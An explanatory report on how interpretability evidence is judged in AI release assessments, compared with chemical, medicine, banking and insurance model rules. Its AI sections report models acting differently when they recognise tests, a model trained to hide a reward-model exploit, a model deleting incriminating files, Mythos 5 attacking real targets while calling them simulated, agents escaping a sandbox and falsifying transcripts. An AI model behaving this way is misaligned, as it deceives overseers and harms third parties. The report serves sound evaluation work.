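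The two kinds of evidence are most useful when one can check the other. In its research on covert sabotage by AI models, Anthropic treats reasoning transcripts cautiously because they may not faithfully reflect the model's reasoning. It compares them with similar runs, and with runs where the researchers removed or altered something, to see whether the behaviour changes as the transcript suggests.

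### What a careful reviewer would ask for

In the earlier example, a developer suppressed a pattern of activity and its model switched off the monitor in 40 of 1,000 tasks. A reviewer could first ask for random baselines, and should ask for more than one because a single random pattern might happen to be harmless. If the developer suppressed 20 random patterns of equal strength and none led the model to switch off the monitor in more than three tasks, the original result would stand out. If the original pattern came from a sparse autoencoder, the reviewer could also ask for the results of the same procedure on a network with scrambled weights.

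The strength of the evidence also depends on how many patterns the researchers tried. If a meaningless pattern has a 1% chance of producing a striking result, a team that tries 200 meaningless patterns should expect about two striking results. To guard against this, researchers can choose their pattern on one set of tasks, write down what they expect suppressing it to do, and then intervene on a separate set of tasks, preferably ones that someone else wrote.

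Even when suppressing a pattern changes the model's behaviour, the developer may have mislabelled what the pattern represents. It might represent caution in general rather than recognition of a test. In that case, suppressing it should also make the model careless in ordinary work, for instance by deleting files without asking. If the pattern is specific to tests, ordinary work should change much less. The reviewer should expect the developer to have looked for such a rival explanation and run an experiment that could distinguish between the two, and to have looked for backup mechanisms before claiming that it had removed a behaviour.

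The developer should state which layers the researchers examined, which kinds of task they used, and how much of the behaviour remains unexplained. In this experiment, the model did not interfere with the monitor in the other 960 tasks, even with the pattern suppressed. It may have had no tendency to interfere, or it may have detected the tests in some other way, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

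Finally, another team should repeat the work, first on the same model and then on its successor, because a new round of training can change what a pattern does. Anyone can do this for the open models in the Goodfire and Anthropic neuron studies. Outside teams can do it for a closed model only if the developer lets them read and alter the model's internal activity.

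## Interpretability evidence in Anthropic's release assessments

Anthropic has published more than any other AI developer about examining a model's internals before release. With each new model, it issues a system card, which describes the model's capabilities and safety tests. The cards since September 2025 show which questions the company used interpretability to answer and, in most cases, how much the answers mattered.

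### A model with a planted aim

Anthropic had already tested the idea on a model in which its researchers had planted a hidden aim. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They trained it on invented documents about these errors, including a claim that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and the model learned to add chocolate where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

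Four teams then looked for the aim without knowing what it was. The three that could inspect the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, did not.

The experiment is good evidence for giving auditors deeper access, but weaker evidence for interpretability. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also probed the model with prompts and searched the training data, where the invented documents explicitly described the errors. Every team that had the weights also had the data, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. An auditor of an ordinary model may not find documents that describe its problems.

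A later tool reduces this doubt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into text. AI auditing agents using this method outperformed the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. But researchers had planted the fault in that model too, and an accidental fault may be harder to recognise.

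### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The running example of a developer that suppresses signs of test recognition closely resembles a real case. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct, such as deleting incriminating files during a gap in logging. It misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80 it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Fortune (2025) quotes it telling researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the share of such reactions was about 13%, much higher than for earlier models.

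A perfect score could mean that the model was safe or that it behaved well only because it had recognised the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how the company tried to tell which was true. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find candidate concepts, or features, and compared how active these were in an early training snapshot and in the final model. Features for "fake or suspicious content" and similar ideas had become more active on the test scenarios. The researchers then suppressed 14 patterns of activity, one at a time. Ten were features, and four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

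Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention testing less often. With some of them suppressed, it also misbehaved, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios. As a control, the researchers steered the model along ten randomly chosen features, and it never misbehaved.

The control makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect, but ten random features is a small sample. If a quarter of all features could cause misbehaviour, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. The random features also matched the strength of only the other features, not the four patterns from paired prompts. One of those four produced the card's most striking example, in which the model deleted the incriminating files. The researchers point out that it did so without any written reasoning, so the intervention may simply have damaged its ability to reason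 through the task.

The researchers also compared the results with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios, but 100 scenarios are too few to distinguish 9% from 11%. A second test, with 50 scenarios that invited the model to sabotage research, is more persuasive. Suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from zero to a few per cent, while Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. In a third test, on financial crime, the rate stayed at zero whatever the researchers suppressed.

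Anthropic also checked whether the patterns mattered when nobody interfered with them, since artificial suppression shows only what a pattern can do. It ran an earlier snapshot of the model 1,000 times and tested whether the natural activity of four features predicted misbehaviour in runs where the model hadn't mentioned a test. The features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but weakly, and explained little of the variation in behaviour between runs.

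Another method, logit diff amplification, needed no account of the model's internal parts. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the new model's scores and an older model's:

amplified score = new + α × (new − old)

If a word that begins a remark about testing scored 1 in the old model and 3 in the new one, setting α to 1 would raise its score to 5. The amplified model remarked on tests more often, and in many cases earlier. In one scenario, the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 treated the situation as real, while the amplified version called it a test. This suggests the ordinary model may have had some of the same information without mentioning it.

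Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but still judged it very likely one of the most trustworthy systems released up to then. The interpretability work didn't reverse that judgement, but without it the company would have had no estimate of how much to discount the model's score of zero. Mowshowitz reached a similar view in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, noting that the model had also improved on tests it couldn't have told apart from real use, so test awareness was probably not the main cause of the improvement.

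The card recommends that examining a model's internals become a standard part of safety testing before release. In October, Anthropic went further in discounting behavioural tests, declining to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had so often remarked that they were tests.

### What later system cards added

Anthropic investigated different questions about later models, using several methods. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the work on Claude Mythos Preview, explains that researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". For Mythos 5, Digital Applied (2026) summarises a study of training episodes in which the model showed hidden signs that it was treating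 its work as graded.

| Model | Question | Method | Result | What Anthropic would have missed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | What lay behind answers that left out concerning information about Anthropic? | Monitoring features | The model's internals conflated role-play with deception | Evidence about motive; the omissions were already visible in the transcripts |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Did the model recognise tests without mentioning it? | Translating activity into text | Yes, in some cases | Those cases |
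| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | How often did it do so? | Analysis of internal activity | In about 29% of behavioural test transcripts | The rate, which Anthropic judged low enough to keep its confidence in the results |
| Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Could its internals distinguish tests from real use? | Analysis of internal activity | Largely yes, with modest effects on behaviour so far | The gap between what the model could detect and what it mentioned |
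| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Did it treat coding tasks in training as graded? | Interpretability tools | In about 24% of episodes where gaming the grader was a high risk | Nearly all of these episodes, since the model rarely mentioned grading |

The Opus 4.5 result is a reason not to read feature labels literally. If a model uses similar internal activity for "roleplay" and "deception", a feature labelled "deception" may be active when the model is only playing a part. The Mythos 5 result is less alarming than its percentage makes it look, because according to Digital Applied the effect changed how the model presented its work, for example by adding hedges, but not the code itself.

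Anthropic has since come to rely on the approach behind the text-translation tool for Opus 4.6. The tool consists of two copies of the language model. The first turns some of the model's internal activity, *h*, into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild *h* from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt version as close to *h* as possible. Leaving something important out of the description should make the rebuilt version less accurate, so training should favor descriptions that include it.

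But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or understandable to people. In the description "a nurse asking about night shifts", for example, the word "nurse" might carry nearly all the information the second copy uses for the reconstruction, and "night shifts" might be an invented detail that doesn't make the reconstruction worse. The researchers therefore checked their findings on Opus 4.6 with other methods. A reviewer should expect similar checks for any important sentence such a tool produces.

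The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might engage in sabotage, and agreed that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was with the alignment assessment, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR's confidence therefore rested partly on experience after release, which a regulator deciding whether to allow a release would not have.

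### When nearly every test looks like a test

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Help Net Security reported that the model voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In December, AISI reported that in its own tests of a pre-release version, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

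In the earlier example, 1,000 clean tests put the upper limit on the true rate of misbehaviour at about 0.3%. If the model recognised 960 of those tests, and recognising a test always prevents misbehaviour, only the other 40 would be informative and the limit would rise to about 7%. A model that misbehaves in 5% of unrecognised cases would still have a 13% chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

This is close to a worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, and if it raised the possibility just as often in real use, its behaviour in tests could still be a fair guide. It matters more whether the model can tell tests from real use, so Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 5's internals largely distinguished the two is in some ways more troubling than the 96% figure.

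Test awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), when AISI tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access in July 2026, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

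A developer therefore can't assume that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested reveals its worst behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers suppressed this awareness, but Mythos 5 might have behaved better if it had treated its targets as real.

The incident also shows the limits of the assessment before release. In June, Anthropic had described Mythos 5's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to an earlier model's, Opus 4.8. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that after the incident, both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. Anthropic had tried to answer the same question for Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier, and a suppression experiment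 on the newer models could help to settle it.

### The interpretability team's own judgement

On 3 December 2026 Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into text was proving easier. Tools that do this translation are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

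The evidence from the system cards supports a more modest role for interpretability than many researchers had hoped for. Interpretability has been most useful to Anthropic for showing that other evidence was weaker than it looked. It has been less useful for showing that a model is safe, because researchers who find no hidden problem may have looked in the wrong place.

Lindsey also gives reasons to expect more work of this kind. After an incident, investigators often need to know what drove a model's decision, and a transcript may not show it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the weakening has been faster than they expected, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's warning about monitoring. If written reasoning continues to lose value as evidence, developers may have to rely on internal monitors before those monitors are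 ready.

### Who can check the evidence

In nearly all of these studies, Anthropic chose the question, ran the experiment and judged the result. For example, its researchers tuned the strength of the Sonnet 4.5 interventions by trial and error, aiming for the largest visible effect that did not make the model incoherent. Another team might have chosen a different strength and got 4% or 15%.

Outsiders have had several kinds of access. To review another section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages left out of the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In a separate pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk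 Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This statement is useful because readers can't assess the redacted material themselves.

In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, compared them to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because METR's access depends on Anthropic's agreement, whereas a bank can't withdraw an examiner's access. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and let it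 use their models for free.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

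The scopes are fairly narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

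Goodfire's inclusion matters because testing a mechanistic claim takes specialist skills as well as access. An outside investigation earlier in the year shows the limits of working without interpretability tools or the model. In July, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that METR's 91-page report never mentions interpretability or activations. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators might have struggled even with full access, since *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that most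 existing techniques perform poorly on long tasks by agents in complex environments.

Giving outsiders access can improve a company's own review before they report anything. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company discovered that its search had missed a set containing a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

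Readers may need to discount a developer's evidence about its own model, but Anthropic has published results that make its models look worse, including the 8–9% for Sonnet 4.5, although it could have stopped at the result of zero. Outsiders can also test some of its methods, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and versions of their tool for open models. But a method that works on an open model may produce wrong results on a closed one, and an outside review of the documents can't correct this. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, assessed how transparent and verifiable the card was, and did not evaluate the models directly.

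The objection is therefore a good reason not to fully trust a particular finding until someone else has repeated it. METR's staff at Anthropic are well placed to try. If their access lets them alter a model's internal activity, they could rerun the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on Mythos 5.2 with 100 random controls instead of ten, all matched in strength to the patterns being tested. Anthropic could ask them to remove confidential details from the report but could not stop them from publishing the result.

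## Chemicals and medicines: evidence rules that several countries share

The OECD's member countries already accepted one another's laboratory data on chemicals when, in 2004, they agreed on what a developer should show about a model that predicts toxicity. These models use a chemical's molecular structure to estimate whether it is harmful, which can spare a company a laboratory study or an animal test. Regulators call them (Q)SAR models, for (quantitative) structure-activity relationships. COM, the UK's expert committee on mutagenicity, describes a SAR as a qualitative link between part of a chemical's structure and the presence or absence of a property. A QSAR quantifies the property.

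A very simple QSAR for fish might be:

toxicity = 0.9 × log P + 1.2

Log P measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more readily a chemical dissolves in oil than in water, so a value of 2 means 100 times more readily. The toxicity scale is also logarithmic. A chemical with a log P of 2 scores 3.0 on it and one with a log P of 4 scores 4.8, which makes the second about 63 times as toxic.

### Five principles and one condition

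The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) restates the five things that should accompany a model. For the fish model, they might look like this.

| Principle | What the developer would supply |
|---|---|
| A defined endpoint | The concentration that kills half the fish of one species within 96 hours |
| An unambiguous algorithm | The equation, and the software version that calculates log P |
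| A defined domain of applicability | Unreactive organic chemicals with a log P between 0 and 6 |
| Appropriate measures of goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity | The errors on the chemicals used to build the model, and on others it had never seen |
| A mechanistic interpretation, if possible | Oily chemicals build up in cell membranes and disrupt them |

The third principle is meant to stop people from applying a good model to chemicals outside its domain. A chemical that reacts with proteins can be far more toxic than its log P suggests, but the equation will still produce a plausible-looking number. If a chemical is clearly outside the domain, the OECD tells assessors to disregard the prediction unless someone can justify using it.

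Only the fifth principle is conditional. The fish model is easy to interpret because it has one input and the biology is well known. A model that predicts harm to unborn offspring might combine 200 structural fragments, and nobody knows all the ways such harm arises. In its 2007 guidance on the principles, the OECD accepted that a mechanistic interpretation is not always scientifically possible, that some models have several, and that a model without one may still be useful to a regulator. It wanted developers to look for a mechanism and document what they found, but it did not want regulators to reject every model that lacked one.

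### How assessors weigh the mechanism

The 2023 framework turned the principles into checklists. Italy's national health institute and the European Chemicals Agency led the work, with more than 40 experts. The checklist for models has ten elements, and only one, the plausibility of the interpretation, concerns mechanism. The assessor records each element as fulfilled, not fulfilled, not documented or not applicable. A model that fails some elements can still be acceptable for some purposes if there is a valid justification.

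The OECD then has assessors examine the individual prediction, because a valid model can still give an unacceptable answer for a particular chemical. Mechanism is one of six elements they consider when judging the prediction's reliability. Others include whether they can reproduce the result and how well the model performs on similar chemicals. Assessors rate the uncertainty of each element as low, medium or high and give more weight to the critical ones. The OECD suggests default weights but lets each authority change them.

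The acceptable level of uncertainty depends on what the prediction is for. An authority that wants to rank 10,000 chemicals for later testing might accept a model that nobody can explain. It would have good reason to want more evidence if a company offered one prediction from the same model in place of a safety study.

Developers should also say whether they chose the mechanism before building the model or interpreted the result afterwards. A chemist can usually think of a plausible explanation for inputs that a computer has already selected. A mechanism chosen in advance could have predicted badly, so its success is better evidence.

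The OECD allows more secrecy than the second principle suggests. If a vendor won't fully disclose its algorithm but the assessor can run the software and get the same prediction, the authority may accept this as enough. Matching results show that the company reported the prediction honestly, but not how the model made it.

### Two predictions for one impurity

Medicines contain traces of chemicals left over from manufacturing, and some of these can damage DNA. Drug regulators and companies from several regions wrote a common guideline on these impurities through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the EU version as *ICH M7(R2) Guideline on assessment and control of DNA reactive (mutagenic) impurities* (2023).

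When an impurity lacks adequate test data, ICH M7 calls for two (Q)SAR predictions of its Ames test result. In this test, laboratories add the chemical to bacteria that cannot make a nutrient they need. The bacteria form colonies only if a mutation restores that ability, so a large increase in colonies indicates that the chemical is a mutagen.

The company needs two predictions of whether an impurity is mutagenic. One must come from expert rules based on structural alerts, which are chemical features that chemists have linked to mutagenicity using the literature and test data. The other must come from a statistical model that learns patterns from past test results. Both should follow the OECD principles. If neither method raises an alert, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without testing it. Experts can overrule any prediction, whether positive, negative or unclear.

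To see what the second prediction adds, suppose 300 of 1,000 impurities are mutagenic, and each method misses 30% of the mutagens and wrongly flags 20% of the other 700.

| | One method | Two methods with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic impurities cleared | 90 | 27 |
| Harmless impurities cleared | 560 | 448 |
| Share of cleared impurities that are mutagenic | 14% | 6% |
| Harmless impurities flagged | 140 | 252 |

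The extra safety comes with 112 more false alarms, which is one reason expert review matters. The benefit would also shrink if the two methods made some of the same errors, which they probably do, since rule-writers and statistical models both learn from published test results.

The white paper *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment*, written while ICH M7 was in draft, reported surveys of drug companies in the US and Europe. Most of the companies relied mainly on expert rules. At every company, at least 78% of the rules' non-mutagenic predictions were correct, and additional expert review often raised that figure above 90%.

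### When the two disagree

Suppose a patient takes 300 mg of a drug every day for many years. One impurity in the drug is an aromatic amine, which has a nitrogen group attached to a ring of carbon atoms. The rule-based system raises an alert because enzymes can convert many such chemicals into a form that binds to DNA. The statistical model predicts a 25% chance of a positive Ames test, which is below its 50% cut-off, so it classifies the impurity as negative.

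The reviewer first checks the basis for each prediction. The statistical model used 20 similar chemicals, of which 17 had tested negative. But only four of the 20 contain the amine, and three of those four tested positive. The model's low score came mostly from chemicals that share the harmless parts of the impurity, so the reviewer accepts the alert over the model's score.

Different evidence could have supported the opposite decision. If 12 of the 20 chemicals had contained both the amine and the same acidic group as the impurity, and all 12 had tested negative, the reviewer could reasonably have concluded that the acidic group made the amine harmless. The reviewer would have to write down this argument for the regulator.

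Because the alert still stands, the company can either keep the impurity below 1.5 micrograms a day, the guideline's usual limit for lifelong treatment, or run the Ames test. For this drug, that limit is five parts per million. A properly conducted negative Ames result would override the alert. If the drug itself contains the same alert and has tested non-mutagenic, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic too.

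If the impurity had been outside the statistical model's domain and the model had given no prediction, the company could not have counted that as a negative result. It would have needed an expert review, and perhaps another model. The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, published in 2024, added a reporting format for results that combine several predictions.

The explanation matters in this procedure because the reviewer uses it to decide which model's prediction to accept. A wrong explanation that leaves the alert in place is less dangerous than it might be in lending, because the company then has to limit the impurity or test it. A bank's validator has no equivalent of the Ames test to run when SHAP and LIME disagree.

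### The draft rule that names SHAP and LIME

The EU took a more prescriptive approach in Annex 22, a draft on AI in medicine factories. The annex would become part of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which set out how companies should make medicines and check their quality. EMA's inspectors developed the draft with PIC/S, an association of more than 50 inspection authorities worldwide, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*.

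PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers models whose use directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. During testing, the system should record which features contributed to each decision. Where applicable, the company should use feature attribution techniques such as SHAP or LIME, or visual tools such as heat maps. Someone must review the features before the company approves the test results.

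Suppose a camera system for rejecting cracked vials catches 99% of them in testing, but heat maps show that it is responding to a scratch on the tray, because the developers photographed all the cracked vials on the same tray. The review would reveal this fault, which the accuracy figure does not show.

But the draft does not require anyone to check that the heat map or SHAP chart is faithful to the model. It also does not address correlated inputs, although the Bank of England's researchers found that SHAP and LIME can rank such inputs very badly. LIME is also an odd choice because the draft accepts only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs, while LIME usually relies on random samples and can explain the same output differently each time unless the company fixes the random seed.

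The ICH was more careful about what it required. It specified two kinds of prediction method but let companies choose the software, so better models can replace older ones without a change to the guideline. Naming SHAP and LIME gives inspectors something definite to ask for, but a company may treat these examples as the standard and do nothing further.

Other parts of the draft are stricter. Test data must be independent of training data, and a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The company must also monitor whether inputs stay within the intended use, a requirement similar to the OECD's domain of applicability.

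In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an example of why this matters. A drug company used an AI tool to classify the risk of manufacturing problems. Each classification looked plausible on its own, and the company's quality team approved them all. When the company compared several months of results, it found that the tool had rated every problem at one site as medium or low risk. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging, and the tool gave low scores when it couldn't find words such as "sterile". A list of influential words might not have helped the reviewers either, because the problem was missing words.

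### Objections and current status

The PIC/S and EU draft would bar drug makers from using generative AI and large language models for critical uses. US bank regulators, by contrast, left banks to choose their own controls for generative AI.

This was one of the main objections in the consultation, which ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. ISPE (2025), an association of pharmaceutical engineers, argued that companies should be able to use such models in critical work if they evaluate them rigorously. It also objected that the draft divides uses into critical and non-critical without clearly defining "critical", even though risk is a matter of degree. It added that differences from other countries' rules would create needless barriers.

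ISPE wanted regulators to specify what they expect and leave companies to decide how to achieve it. It proposed deleting the draft's examples of accuracy measures because readers might treat them as requirements. The same argument applies more strongly to SHAP and LIME, because the limits of explanation methods are much less well understood than those of accuracy measures.

EMA has taken the objection about generative AI seriously. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its inspectors' group, said in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) that the drafters were considering judging a model by its impact and how well a company can reduce the risks, instead of by whether its outputs are deterministic. The agency held an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists several questions, including whether some critical decisions are unsuitable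 for generative AI whatever the guardrails and oversight.

In February, EMA (2026) expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year. Its inspectors planned to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter (EMA, *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group*, 2026). On 25 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described the annex as a work in progress, so the clause on SHAP and LIME could change before it takes effect.

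### What depends on having a laboratory test

The OECD could make explanation conditional because toxicity predictions can be checked against test results. Laboratories have run the Ames test on thousands of chemicals, so developers can hold back some of the results to test their models. A company that doubts a prediction can also test the chemical.

Even so, the 2023 framework gives no guidance on measuring how well a model predicts new chemicals, because the experts involved found no scientific consensus. The Ames test also detects mutations in bacteria, which are only a proxy for the cancer risk that regulators care about. ICH M7 has a separate class for known mutagens whose potential to cause cancer is unknown.

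A bank's credit model is fairly close to this situation, because the bank eventually learns which of its borrowers defaulted.

A general-purpose model is much further from meeting these rules. "The model does not intend to deceive its operators" is not a defined endpoint, because no agreed test measures intentions. A developer can count how often the model switches off a monitor, but a capable model, unlike the bacteria used in chemical tests, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A domain of applicability is also hard to define for a system that people use for almost anything. Researchers can plant faults in models to create cases with known answers, as Anthropic did when it trained a model to have a hidden objective, but a method that finds planted faults may miss accidental ones.

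A regulator has little else to check a general-purpose model against, so it has more reason to want a mechanistic explanation than it would for a toxicity model, but it is less able to confirm that the explanation is right. It could still borrow the ICH M7 procedure for handling disagreement. If a probe of the model's internal activity found no sign of deception but the model's written reasoning looked suspicious, the developer would have to treat the suspicion as correct until a reviewer explained in writing, with evidence, why it was mistaken.

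## One mechanistic finding judged by each regime

A bank uses a neural network to score loan applications. The network never receives an applicant's address, but its developers have found a group of neurons whose combined activity correlates closely with the applicant's neighbourhood. The network apparently infers the neighbourhood from other inputs, such as employer and shopping habits. When the developers hold the group's combined activity at its average value, in effect switching it off, 400 of the 10,000 decisions in their test set (4%) change. The parts of the network they can explain, including this group, account for 60% of the variation in its scores.

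The file is invented, but it has the usual strengths and weaknesses of such work: a causal result, partial coverage and no outside check.

### What the file shows

The experiment shows that the component affects some decisions, provided that switching off random groups of neurons has much less effect. It does not show that "neighbourhood" is the right label. The component might follow house prices or local unemployment instead, and the difference would matter legally.

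The 4% is an average, so the effect could be much larger for a small group. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants live in poorer districts, and 250 of the 400 changed decisions are theirs. The component would then affect the outcome for 25% of applicants in those districts and about 1.7% of everyone else.

The developers also need to say what the 60% measures. The share of variation in scores that their explanation accounts for is a reasonable choice. If they meant that the explanation correctly predicts 60% of decisions, and the bank approves 70% of applicants, a rule that approved everyone would predict better.

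Finding one component is enough to show that neighbourhood affects loan decisions. It doesn't show that switching that component off would solve the problem, because neighbourhood could also affect decisions through the 40% that nobody has explained.

The finding comes from the bank's own developers, but it is awkward for the bank, which makes it more believable.

### The bank's supervisors

The judgements below are inferences from the authorities' texts, not decisions that any of them has made.

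In the United States, the bank agencies' guidance covers the network because the network is neither generative nor agentic. A validator would ask whether the design makes sense for lending. The file is an "interpretability measure" that helps answer this by showing that the network has learned something its designers withheld from it. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also mention conflicts of interest between development and validation groups, so the validator has good reason to repeat the experiment.

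The file would still be only supporting evidence. An examiner could not have criticised the bank solely for benchmarking the network against another model instead of examining its internals. If the component led the bank to break discrimination law, the agencies could act on the breach, but they would probably give more weight to approval rates for different groups than to evidence about the neurons.

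The British text deals with bias more directly. The PRA expects developers to ensure that a model's data has "no inappropriate bias", and it lets a bank count the potential for bias when rating the model's complexity. The file would therefore be a reason to raise the rating and review the network more deeply.

The bank might want to leave the component switched off. The PRA would expect it to justify and record this adjustment and have it independently validated. If the change was material, the bank would also have to compare both versions of the network with actual outcomes. That could be difficult if, say, 300 of the 400 changed decisions are refusals that become approvals. The bank never lent to those 300 people, so it has no record of whether they would have repaid.

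The European Central Bank (ECB) might find the component reassuring, because it wants a capital model to have an economic rationale, and people in a town that is losing jobs may plausibly be more likely to default. But the ECB also wants evidence of how much each key input contributes to each prediction, and the file would not provide that, since neighbourhood is not an input. The bank would also have to show that the component reappears when it retrains the network.

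A good rationale is not always available. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which the Dutch central bank and markets authority pointed out that AI can produce unintuitive results that estimate credit exposure better than traditional models do. A mechanistic finding could help by showing where such a result came from, but the bank would still have to persuade the ECB that the result was plausible.

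### Insurance supervisors and the tools they name

An insurer could use a similar network to set premiums. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) writes global standards for the authorities that oversee insurers. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) explains how existing international principles apply to systems like this one. The paper proposes no new standards, according to Asia Insurance Review's *IAIS releases final version of its application paper* (2025).

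IAIS wants supervisors to require insurers to meaningfully explain the outcomes of their AI systems, especially outcomes that materially affect customers or solvency. It suggests that an insurer could use only simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. Or its use of a complex model "could be conditional" on tools such as LIME or Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. The insurer should document the limitations of these tools. If the tools are too limited or the risk is high, it could choose a simpler model.

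IAIS also gives an example in which an insurer uses SHAP to tell a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. These percentages don't show whether each factor raised or lowered the premium, although SHAP's original amounts do. Suppose the average premium is £600, and SHAP adds £80 for driving history, subtracts £60 for the vehicle and adds £40 for location, giving £660. Ignoring the signs, these amounts are about 44%, 33% and 22% of the total adjustment. A customer told that vehicle type had a 33% impact might buy a different car, although their current one was lowering the premium.

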